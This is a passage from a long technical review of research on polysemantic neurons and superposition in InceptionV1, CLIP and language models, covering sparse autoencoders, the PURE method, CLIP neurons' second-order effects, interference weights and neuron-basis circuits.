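For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range, and the formula held fairly well. A layer for 256 features would need more than 16,384 neurons to bring the expected number below one, because the number of pairs of features grows with the square of the number of features.

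This case also separates two definitions of superposition. There are fewer features than neurons, so by a simple count there is no superposition. But for the two features above, the matrix of dot products is

[1 −1; −1 1]

The matrix has a determinant of 0 and therefore no inverse, so the code counts as superposition under Elhage and colleagues' test. The test detects directions that are not independent, whether or not a shortage of neurons is the cause.

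### Was the mixing deliberate?

Incidental polysemanticity weakens the argument from the car circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". That argument relied on InceptionV1 separating cars from dogs before mixing them. In the small network, the features also arrive separately, one per input, but training mixes some of them even though this works no better than giving each feature its own neuron. A pure car neuron followed by mixed neurons is therefore not enough to show that the mixing is useful.

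But this mechanism does not explain the car circuit, because it concentrates each feature on a single neuron, and Olah and colleagues found the car signal on at least three.

It also fails to explain 4e:55. In the small network, two features can share a neuron only if one makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to 4e:55, so its activation cannot be negative, and it fires positively for both cats and cars. In the small network, training would remove a collision with matching signs like this one. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that features might also share a neuron harmlessly if they occur in different contexts and the network can use the context to tell them apart. This would fit 4e:55 better, but the experiments with 256 features do not test it.

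The training data also make sharing unusually easy, because no two features appear together. If both features in the example above were present, their activations of 1 and −1 would add up to 0, and the network would output neither. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features appeared together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

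The penalty on activations is also artificial, since few networks use one. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, so the mechanism does not depend on this particular penalty. It does need something that favours representing a feature with few neurons.

If much of the mixing in real networks is accidental, different remedies might work. Adding neurons eliminates superposition once there are enough for all the features, but reduces accidental sharing only gradually. The preliminary report suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing the training. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. This resembles the "unfolding" that Olah and colleagues had proposed, but would not require listing the neuron's meanings beforehand.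 The report does not say whether this works in practice.

### Features that lie between the axes

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) pointed out that overlapping feature directions are only one of several causes of polysemantic neurons. In *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024), Chan described three ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Chan had noticed that researchers and grant-makers often treated "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms, although polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is a possible explanation for it.

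The simplest case is a layer whose features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 5 when an image shows neither a cat nor a car. A cat adds 3 to A and 4 to B. A car adds 4 to A and subtracts 3 from B. The directions (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The next layer can therefore compute:

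cat = 0.6(A − 5) + 0.8(B − 5)

car = 0.8(A − 5) − 0.6(B − 5)

| In the image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Cat readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A cat | 8 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| A car | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who studied neuron A alone would call it a cat-and-car neuron. But there are only two features for two neurons, and the features do not interfere with each other, even when both are present.

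The example needs a resting level above zero because a ReLU layer has no negative activations. If the neurons rest at zero, features can only raise their activations, and two such directions are at right angles only if they share no neurons. The curve detector 3b:379 in InceptionV1 is inactive 89% of the time, so it rests at zero, and other neurons in the model may well do the same. Features could still share neurons without superposition if their directions were independent but not at right angles, as in the earlier example of (1, 0) for a dog and (1, 1) for a car.

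A code of this kind could explain both 4e:55 and the car signal on dog neurons, provided the layers had no more features than neurons. It could also explain how CLIP recognizes San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron. But ReLU encourages features to line up with the neurons, so the explanation must also include a reason why they do not. Chan gives three possible reasons.

Chan considers one of the most likely alternatives to superposition to be that training might settle on a solution that works well but is not the best one. Rare features make this easier. If two independent features each appear in 1% of images, exactly one of them appears in 1.98% of images and both appear in 0.01%. Errors that occur only when both are present therefore have little influence on training. Chan also trained small networks on simple tasks, such as computing the absolute value of each input. Even networks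 with enough neurons to solve the task perfectly settled on polysemantic solutions.

This affects one of the main links between the toy models and InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. They attribute this to later layers detecting rarer things, because rarer features favour superposition. But rarer features also weaken the pressure to separate features that could each have their own neuron, so the rise with depth fits both explanations.

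Another possible reason is that features often occur together, so one neuron represents a combination of them. This fits CLIP neurons that respond to related subjects, such as mornings and breakfast, better than it fits the one that responds to Christmas and "ass". For it to explain 4e:55, cats and cars would have to be correlated in the training photographs, perhaps through some property of the images that people overlook. The Distill articles do not look for such a correlation. Chan doubts that correlation can explain the clearest cases in language models, where the concepts seem entirely unrelated.

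The computation itself might also call for a mixture. A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the product of two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Some of the network's neurons will then respond to x + y. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 2) outputs 1 when one input is 3 and the other is 0. A researcher who varied one input at a time might label it OR(x, y), even though the network uses the sum. Chan concedes that one could equally call x + y the real feature and say the researcher had looked for the wrong thing.

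A comment on the post makes a similar point with entropy. Someone who knew little thermodynamics might find a direction that becomes more active both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and call it polysemantic even though it tracks only entropy. InceptionV1's neuron 4a:406 is a modest example, since its responses to curves at three angles made sense once photographs suggested that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans. A hidden concept might also unite the cats and cars that neuron 4e:55 responds to, but this explanation can't be tested until someone proposes one.

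### Non-linear codes and memorization

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the network does not represent features as directions. In a linear code, moving further along a direction means more of the same feature. In a non-linear code, different strengths of activation can mean different things. For example, a later layer can detect activations near 2 by computing

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

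This is 1 when a is 2, and 0 when a is at most 1 or at least 3. Computing it takes three neurons and then another weighted sum, whereas one neuron is enough to read a direction.

Chan cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* as evidence for non-linear codes in InceptionV1. Multiplying all the activations in one layer by the same number changed the network's answer from "cougar" to "fire screen" for one photograph, and from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag" for another. Scaling doesn't change the direction of the activation vector, so in a purely linear code it should only make the same features stronger.

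But the result is also compatible with linear features in superposition. In the earlier example of a car feature spread over four dog neurons, doubling the activation for a single dog was enough to pass the threshold for a car. Chan also cautions that InceptionV1 normalizes its activations by fixed amounts after training, so the result may not apply to newer language models.

In CLIP, the "Ghana" neuron is a better candidate for a non-linear code because it activates strongly for national symbols and moderately for ethnicity. If later layers treated these two activation ranges differently, the neuron would carry a different meaning in each. Goh and colleagues did not test whether they do, and both subjects may be evidence for the same region.

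Activation strength does not seem to separate the meanings of neuron 4e:55, because images optimized to activate it very strongly still show both cats and cars. More generally, Chan expects non-linear codes to play a limited part, since researchers can often detect or change what a network represents using simple directions.

Chan's remaining possibility is a "compositional representation without 'features'", in which the network gives each memorized item an arbitrary code. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of ImageNet's thousand categories its own. Each neuron would fire for about half the categories, with nothing to connect them. Such a code is closer to the arbitrary patterns for coloured shapes that Olah counted as superposition than to the combinations of emotion neurons in CLIP, where each neuron means something by itself. Chan's possibility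 differs from Olah's example in whether every memorized item counts as a feature.

Such codes poorly explain most of what researchers found in InceptionV1 and CLIP. A neuron in an arbitrary code should not respond to just a few recognizable subjects, as 4e:55 does, and the code would not include curve detectors or a Spider-Man neuron. At most, arbitrary codes might describe neurons nobody can interpret, such as the three in the CLIP sample or some in InceptionV1's last layers. Mathematicians have shown that networks can store arbitrary codes, but Chan notes that their constructions often need weights so large or so small that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

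Chan had no example from a real network of polysemantic neurons without superposition, and still thought that superposition probably caused a substantial fraction of them. But listing what excites each neuron cannot establish that superposition is the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that such lists do not show how many features a layer has or how their directions are arranged. The strongest evidence for superposition would be recovering more features from a layer's activations than the layer has neurons.

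The right remedy also depends on the cause. Olah and colleagues had linked their remedies to research on disentangling representations, but Chan points out that such research nearly always assumes far fewer important variables than the network has dimensions. Disentangling methods could help if features merely lie between the axes, because rotating the activation space would give each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than neurons.

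## 2024 to 2026: the same questions with newer tools

Showing that a layer holds more features than neurons requires a way to find features that nobody has labelled in advance. Since 2023, the most common tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers first used it widely on language models. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied it to InceptionV1, and other researchers returned to polysemantic neurons in newer classifiers and in CLIP.

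### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard design, as described by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, has two parts. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of numbers f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f, together with the direction it adds to x̂, is called a latent. The researcher chooses how many latents there are, usually several times the number of neurons. Training minimizes

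L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes active latents. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The invented layer of four dog neurons, in which a car makes every neuron fire at 0.5, shows how this can recover a feature that has no neuron of its own. With latents along the four axes only, the autoencoder needs all four at 0.5 to reconstruct the car's activations, for a penalty of 2λ. With an extra latent in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), it needs only that latent, at 1, and the penalty falls to λ. Training therefore favours a latent for cars, even though the autoencoder has no labels.

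The same penalty can give misleading results. Suppose one neuron detects pairs of round, shiny things, another detects cats and a third detects cars. A cat produces (1, 1, 0) and a car produces (1, 0, 1). Latents along the axes reconstruct either one with a penalty of 2λ, but a latent along (1, 1, 0) and another along (1, 0, 1) reduce the penalty to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder would then split the round-and-shiny neuron between a cat latent and a car latent, as if it were polysemantic, even though it detects one shared property. So if an autoencoder split 4e:55 into cats and cars, that would not show whether cats and cars have something in common.

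Weak features are also a problem. If a feature of strength s has its own latent with activation f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* covers the five layers whose neurons the Circuits researchers sorted into families in 2020. Its autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b each use only one branch to save computation.

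| Layer | Neurons included | Latents per neuron | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3 × 3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5 × 5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The paper gives only the number of latents per neuron. The last column multiplies this factor by the number of neurons, assuming that where there is a branch, the factor applies to it.

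Gorton trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. Most positions in a photograph, such as patches of background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. The resulting dictionaries (sets of latents) may therefore describe weak activations less well, and the 2020 purity tests had done the least to rule out undiscovered features in that range. To interpret the latents, Gorton used optimized images and photographs drawn at random from ten equal bands of activation, not just the photographs that activated them most.

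Some latents helped to explain neurons that the 2020 taxonomy could not place. The autoencoder split neuron 44 of conv2d1 into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. It divided neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector. Since a fur boundary is a kind of boundary, an autoencoder may also divide neurons whose responses already belong together.

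Curve detectors gave the clearest results because the 2020 study had established a good test for them. The ten curve neurons in mixed3b are unevenly spaced in orientation, and no neuron responds to curves at some orientations. Gorton measured how both the neurons and the latents responded to drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. Gorton plots the gaps and the latents that fill them but does not list the angles.

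Since a latent's activation depends only on the activations of neurons, some neurons in the branch must already have carried information about these curves. The paper does not trace the new detectors back to those neurons. Neurons such as 3b:359 are likely candidates. This "double curve" detector, already listed in the 2020 taxonomy, responds to curves at two very different orientations.

Gorton found that 3b:359 is made up mainly of three latents. Two of them respond to one curve each, and the third responds to both, as the neuron does. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve latent's maximum activation fell and the single-curve latents' maximum activations grew.

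This fits Gorton's view that 3b:359 combines two features. But a stronger penalty also favours such a split when a neuron detects one shared property, as in the example of round, shiny things. Neuron 4a:406 is a reason for caution, because its curve responses turned out to fit the tops of cups and pans. The paper includes no search for a similar explanation of 3b:359.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and believes its examples are representative, but does not try to show this systematically. The paper also leaves open whether later layers use the new curve detectors. If they do, a circle detector in mixed4a should take input from them at orientations that have no curve neuron, just as it takes input from the known curve neurons at other orientations.

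After the paper first appeared, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all branches of mixed3b together. The 5 × 5 branch contains a fifth of the layer's neurons, and no latent lies entirely inside it. The latents most concentrated there are disproportionately curve detectors, and they have about 80% of their positive weight in the branch. Many others seem to be spread across several branches, so the single-branch dictionaries miss part of what the layer represents. The result also qualifies the earlier finding that all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5 × 5 branch, since the directions for curves extend beyond it.

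### Does each latent stand for one feature?

Gorton chose the dictionary's size of 768 latents for 96 neurons, so the size does not show that the branch represents 768 features. Latents can be duplicates, and several can share one feature.

Latents are most likely to share a property when it varies continuously. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, which needs only two dimensions. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, until dozens of latents "tiled" the circle. Curve orientation is also circular, so a new curve detector might just cover another small range of orientations.

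Tiling can use up latents that would otherwise find rarer features. Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving n latents to one feature reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. Michaud and colleagues show that if β is smaller than α, the number of features that N latents discover grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. In one of the simulations, so many latents represented a single continuous feature that an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

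Tiling may be less common in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be strong or weak, extra latents stopped improving the autoencoders at about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that real autoencoders avoid the problem. In mixed3b, however, a meaningful fraction of a dictionary's 7,680 latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. These could be tiles or duplicates, and the paper does not establish which.

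Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) analyzes a feature's orientations together rather than treating each as a separate discovery. Its method learns to predict the activations for transformed copies of an image, such as rotated ones, from the activations for the original. In mixed3b, the method grouped related features into families. It also showed that a curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, whereas a line feature does so after half a turn.

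Other researchers have dropped the assumption that a feature is a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and describe an image with a few active blocks. A block for faces, for example, had different regions for the nose and the eyes. All three versions of the method described the activations of vision models more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in a summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that most concepts in these models are multidimensional.

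This would change one of the three claims of March 2020, that features correspond to directions. It would also change how many features a layer can hold without superposition. A layer of 528 neurons, the size of mixed4d, has room for 528 one-dimensional features but only 176 three-dimensional ones. A layer could therefore be in superposition even if it had fewer features than neurons.

### What about the cat-and-car neuron?

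Gorton's paper interprets latents only from layers earlier in InceptionV1 than the neurons that prompted the superposition hypothesis. It does not mention 4e:55 or the car circuit. It reports preliminary autoencoders for mixed4e, which contains 4e:55, and for mixed5b, but uses them only to measure how their latents spread over the branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* goes deeper into the network and gives examples of superposition across layers. Its proposals for future work include automated interpretation and a display of all features at once, which suggests that researchers were still far from a full account of these layers.

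*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) returned to the car circuit in InceptionV1. Its method scores connections between neurons by multiplying activations by gradients, and it recovered the circuit without a person tracing the weights. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), the 2024 method builds one circuit from a few example images, so it tends to merge the concepts the examples share.

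Later work has used the part of the circuit that builds a car from windows, wheels and car bodies as a model. Hamblin and colleagues also took this as a typical circuit when they designed their pruning method. The argument for superposition depends on the next step, where the car signal passes to neurons that mainly detect dogs. No later study seems to have tested that step or decomposed 4e:55.

### PURE: splitting a neuron by its inputs

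In 2020, Olah and colleagues had hoped to "unfold" a network so that several pure features replaced each polysemantic neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, do something similar on paper, without changing the network. They assume that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, and sort the neuron's images according to which circuit was active:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate neuron k most.
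2. For each image, calculate how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed, using Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A_k/∂Aᵢ, where A is a neuron's activation.
3. Divide the resulting lists of contributions into clusters. Each cluster is a "virtual neuron".
4. For a new image, calculate the contributions and assign the image to the nearest cluster.

Suppose a neuron receives input from a whisker detector and a headlight detector, each with a weight of 0.5, and ignores a grass detector. A cat on grass activates the whisker detector at 4 and the grass detector at 10, and a car on grass activates the headlight detector at 4 and the grass detector at 10. The contributions from whiskers, headlights and grass are (2, 0, 0) for the cat and (0, 2, 0) for the car, so the images are easy to separate. The activations themselves would look alike, because grass dominates both.

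Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of the ImageNet classifiers ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, it separated one neuron's images of shaggy dogs from its images of mazes, and another neuron's images of printed letters from its images of orcas. A third neuron responded to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

To score the results, they cropped each image to the part that excited the neuron and used CLIP to measure how different the crops were. A good split has small distances within clusters and large distances between them. In all three networks, and with two to five clusters per neuron, PURE did better than an earlier method that clusters activations. On ResNet-101, it did almost as well as clustering the crops by appearance with DINOv2, another large vision model.

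The same distances give a rough idea of how common polysemantic neurons are. For a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, splitting the images into two groups made each group much more uniform, and the paper concludes that most neurons are fairly pure. Yet Dreyer and colleagues judged three of five randomly chosen neurons to be polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference again shows how much such estimates depend on the criterion.

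Neuron 271 shows that CLIP is an imperfect test of whether different images excite a neuron through a shared feature. The neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills because they look different overall. Nobody has settled whether cats and cars also share a feature that excites 4e:55. Applying PURE to that neuron would take little extra work, but finding separate inputs for cats and cars would not show that the two are unrelated, for the same reason as with the subcircuits of Hamblin and colleagues.

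PURE has limits as a way of unfolding neurons. It assigns each image to one virtual neuron, so a photograph of a shaggy dog in a maze can count as a dog or a maze, but not both. It also uses only the strongest activations, and the researcher decides how many clusters to make.

### What CLIP's neurons contribute to its output

In 2021, Goh and colleagues judged 38 of 50 sampled CLIP neurons to be interpretable from the images and words that excite them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) asked instead what a neuron does to the model's output. They studied versions of CLIP that process images with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches. Its attention layers move information between the patches, and its MLP layers contain the neurons. The final description of the image comes from an extra "class token"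 that collects information from the patches.

A neuron's direct effect on this output is negligible. Removing the neuron and measuring what changes is also uninformative, because other neurons often make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured the second-order effect, the part that reaches the output through exactly one later attention head, a unit that moves information:

φ(I) = Σ (p · a) · (P W w)

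For image I, p is the neuron's activation on a patch, and a is the attention weight a head gives that patch when it updates the class token. The neuron writes the vector w, the head multiplies it by the matrix W, and P maps the result into the shared image-text space. The sum covers all patches and all later attention heads.

To find out when these effects matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages. In a model with 12 layers, the neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Averaging the effects of every neuron in layer 9 reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. But each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images. When the researchers kept the original effects for those images and averaged the rest, accuracy hardly changed. A neuron may fire for many more images than that without influencing the output significantly.

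Each neuron's effects also lay roughly along a single direction in the space shared by images and texts, so a program could describe the neuron by approximating that direction with a weighted sum of text directions. The program chose the texts from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations preserved most of the model's accuracy.

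For one neuron, the words with the largest weights included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". Its image descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds in a bullmastiff's neck. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several, often unrelated concepts, and give ships and cars as an example.

Goh and colleagues might have called some of these neurons multifaceted rather than polysemantic, because by the 2021 standard a neuron for one topic is not polysemantic. Yachts, motorhomes and limousines are all vehicles, and another neuron's words, "snowy", "frost" and "advent", all relate to winter. A list of several texts is also weak evidence of several meanings, because the method is designed to find many texts for each neuron. The photographs with the largest effects are better evidence, and they also show mixtures, such as cars and boats.

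The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Gandelsman and colleagues studied a different kind of network and give no percentage to compare with the 76% that Goh and colleagues found interpretable. They also looked at how neurons affect the output, whereas Goh and colleagues looked at what activates them. A neuron can have understandable inputs and still push the output towards more than one concept.

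Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether these mixtures cause mistakes, which is closer to the question of interference. For a pair of categories such as dog and deer, they found the neurons that best distinguish the two and collected words that those neurons connect with the wrong category. They then used a language model to write scenes that combined these words with the right category, and an image generator to draw the scenes.

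| Object shown → CLIP's wrong answer | Words from neurons | Words similar to the wrong category | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The numbers show how many of 100 images fooled the model, averaged over three runs. The comparison with similar words matters most because it shows that the neurons reveal confusions that similarity of meaning alone does not predict. This is better evidence of harm than the igloo that Mu and Andreas pasted into a corridor, since it covers five pairs of categories and many images. But apart from dogs and deer, at most 8% of the images fooled CLIP, so other neurons usually correct the confusion.

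### What do small and large weights mean?

Circuit analysis requires interpreting the weights between neurons or latents as well as the neurons or latents themselves. In 2021, the Circuits researchers worried that a long tail of small weights might hide something important. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that the weights between features can be misleading even when a researcher has found the right features, because when features share neurons, the connections between them overlap too.

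In the layer of four dog neurons, for example, the effective weight from a car to the car readout is 1, and the effective weight from each dog to the car readout is ½. The weight of ½ is a side effect of sharing neurons, and the network would do better without it. Olah and colleagues call such weights interference weights. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that the network treats dogs as evidence for cars.

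Olah and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different starting points, the useful weights were large in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Ignoring small weights would therefore not remove the interference and might discard useful connections. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

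In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer network trained on ordinary text and code. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between its words or word fragments, positions, features and outputs. They called a weight helpful if removing it made the model's predictions worse, and harmful if removing it made them better. The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, and this weight was harmful whenever it affected the output.

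Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers estimated how much each weight changed the model's output. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects increased the model's loss by about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so tens of millions remained to be explained.

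The argument should apply to InceptionV1, because its bottlenecks also pass many signals through few channels. Training cannot set all the expanded weights independently, so strengthening a neuron's connection to one dog detector may also change its connection to the car detector 4c:447. The positive weights from 4c:447 to the three dog neurons might therefore be interference rather than a way of storing cars, and we could not tell which from their size. Nobody has yet measured which weights in InceptionV1 are helpful in this sense.

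### Are neurons good enough after all?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption, made in much of the work on sparse autoencoders, that neurons are a poor basis for circuits. The paper compares neurons with autoencoder latents in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model has to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "The parents are".

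A method first ranks neurons or latents by their estimated influence on this choice. The researchers then keep the top-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing kept and 3.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

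Arora and colleagues found two reasons why neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which are weighted sums of its neurons' activations. No non-linear function acts on each output separately, so individual outputs have no special status. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating influence as well, neurons matched autoencoders, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results.

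They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way.

This result supports the Circuits researchers' decision to start with neurons, and they had already used activations after the ReLU. But a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons. In a test with cats and dogs but no cars, 4e:55 could be a reliable cat detector because its response to cars would never matter. Subject–verb agreement is a similarly narrow task. The experiments therefore show that neurons can be enough to explain a single behaviour, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning or that the model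 has no superposition.

It also isn't clear that the result extends to vision models. Arora and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in recent language models, which multiply two signals together, may encourage sparse activity, and InceptionV1 doesn't multiply signals this way. A similar test on InceptionV1 could compare neurons with latents on a task that separates cats from dogs, then add photographs of cars. If neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, circuits made of neurons should need more neurons to tell cats from cars, while circuits made of pure latents should need fewer changes.
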